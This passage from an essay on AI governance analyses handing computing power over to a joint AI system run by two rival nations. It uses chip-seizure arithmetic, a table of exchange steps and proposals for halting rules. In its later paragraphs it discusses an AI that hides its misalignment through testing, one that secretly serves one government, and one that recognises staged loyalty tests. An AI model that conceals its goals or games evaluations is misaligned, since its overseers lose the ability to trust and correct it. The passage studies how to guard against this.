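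The danger of a seizure depends mostly on whether the violator could use the chips. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading nuclear plants among the powers, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have theirs. If half of the joint system's chips were in each founder's territory, the system would lose half its computing power in a seizure. Its research would slow by a factor of about 1.6, which it could survive. In *AI 2027*, the new chips can run only the joint system, so the violator would gain nothing usable. But if the violator could break the lock, it would have as many chips as the system had left. If a third of the chips were in neutral countries and a third in each founder's territory, the system would still have twice as many as the violator, though the neutral hosts would gain the same leverage as Mongolia and Canada have in Plan A.

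### The exposed months of a handover

During a handover, both national systems are already weaker, and the joint system has not yet been tested by a violation. *AI 2027* tries to limit the danger by having both countries exchange their old chips in small steps and finish together. Small steps offer less protection than they appear to, because a step of the same size matters more towards the end.

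The table shows an exchange in ten equal steps. Each side starts with 100 old chips, and the violator secretly keeps ten that it claims to have exchanged. When it breaks out, it shuts down the joint system's chips on its own soil. The last three columns give the violator's strength relative to its rival's, depending on how useful the joint chips on the rival's soil are.

| Old chips the rival has exchanged | Old chips left: violator, rival | Joint chips useless | A tenth as useful as old chips | As useful as old chips |
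|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100, 90 | 1.11 to 1 | 1.10 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 50 | 60, 50 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.09 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 90 | 20, 10 | 2 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 10, 0 | a monopoly | 1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |

If the joint system doesn't help, the violator's advantage grows with each step and ends in a monopoly, as it would with no joint system. But even if each joint chip is worth only a tenth of an old one, the violator has no advantage by the end, because it kept only a tenth of its old chips. In general, each joint chip has to be worth at least the fraction of the old stock that a violator could hide. If inspectors could be sure of finding all but 1.5%, a joint chip would need to be worth only 1.5% of an old one in a conflict.

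This result is based only on the number of chips and assumes that the joint system is on the victim's side. If the joint system secretly served the violator, the violator would also control all of the joint chips, and the danger would grow with every step of the exchange. The violator would have three times its rival's strength at the halfway point and 19 times once the rival had exchanged 90 chips. A joint system that only performs badly is a tolerable risk during the exchange.

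Smaller steps towards the end would deal with the first risk. If both sides exchanged a tenth of their remaining old chips at each step, a party that secretly skipped one step would gain at most a 1.11-to-1 advantage. They would need 44 steps instead of ten to get below 1% of the original stock, which would take about ten months at one step a week. The extra steps would also give each side more chances to check the other's deliveries.

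A longer handover would also give both sides more time to test the joint system, but testing may not reveal its loyalties. Kokotajlo warns that an AI which knows it is misaligned could hide this until it no longer needs to. Such a system would behave well throughout a long trial and become dangerous only once the old systems were gone. The founders would learn more by staging violations, some of which appeared to come from each of them, without telling the system which violations were real. If it responded firmly to one government's violations but excused the other's, they could stop the exchange while both still had old chips to run. If it treated them alike, they would have some evidence of fairness, though a capable enough system might recognise the tests.

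The delay would also create risks. A government that came to doubt the joint system halfway through would see its own AI weakening every week, and might conclude that it had to break out soon or lose the chance. Its rival could reasonably fear this and consider moving first. The parties could reduce this pressure by agreeing in advance that either may halt the exchange at any step without breaching the agreement, and that both would then keep their remaining old chips. An honest government with doubts could then stop openly instead of breaking out. A violator could also stop when it suited it best, but if each step covered a tenth of the remaining old chips, stopping would leave the two sides' declared chips nearly equal.
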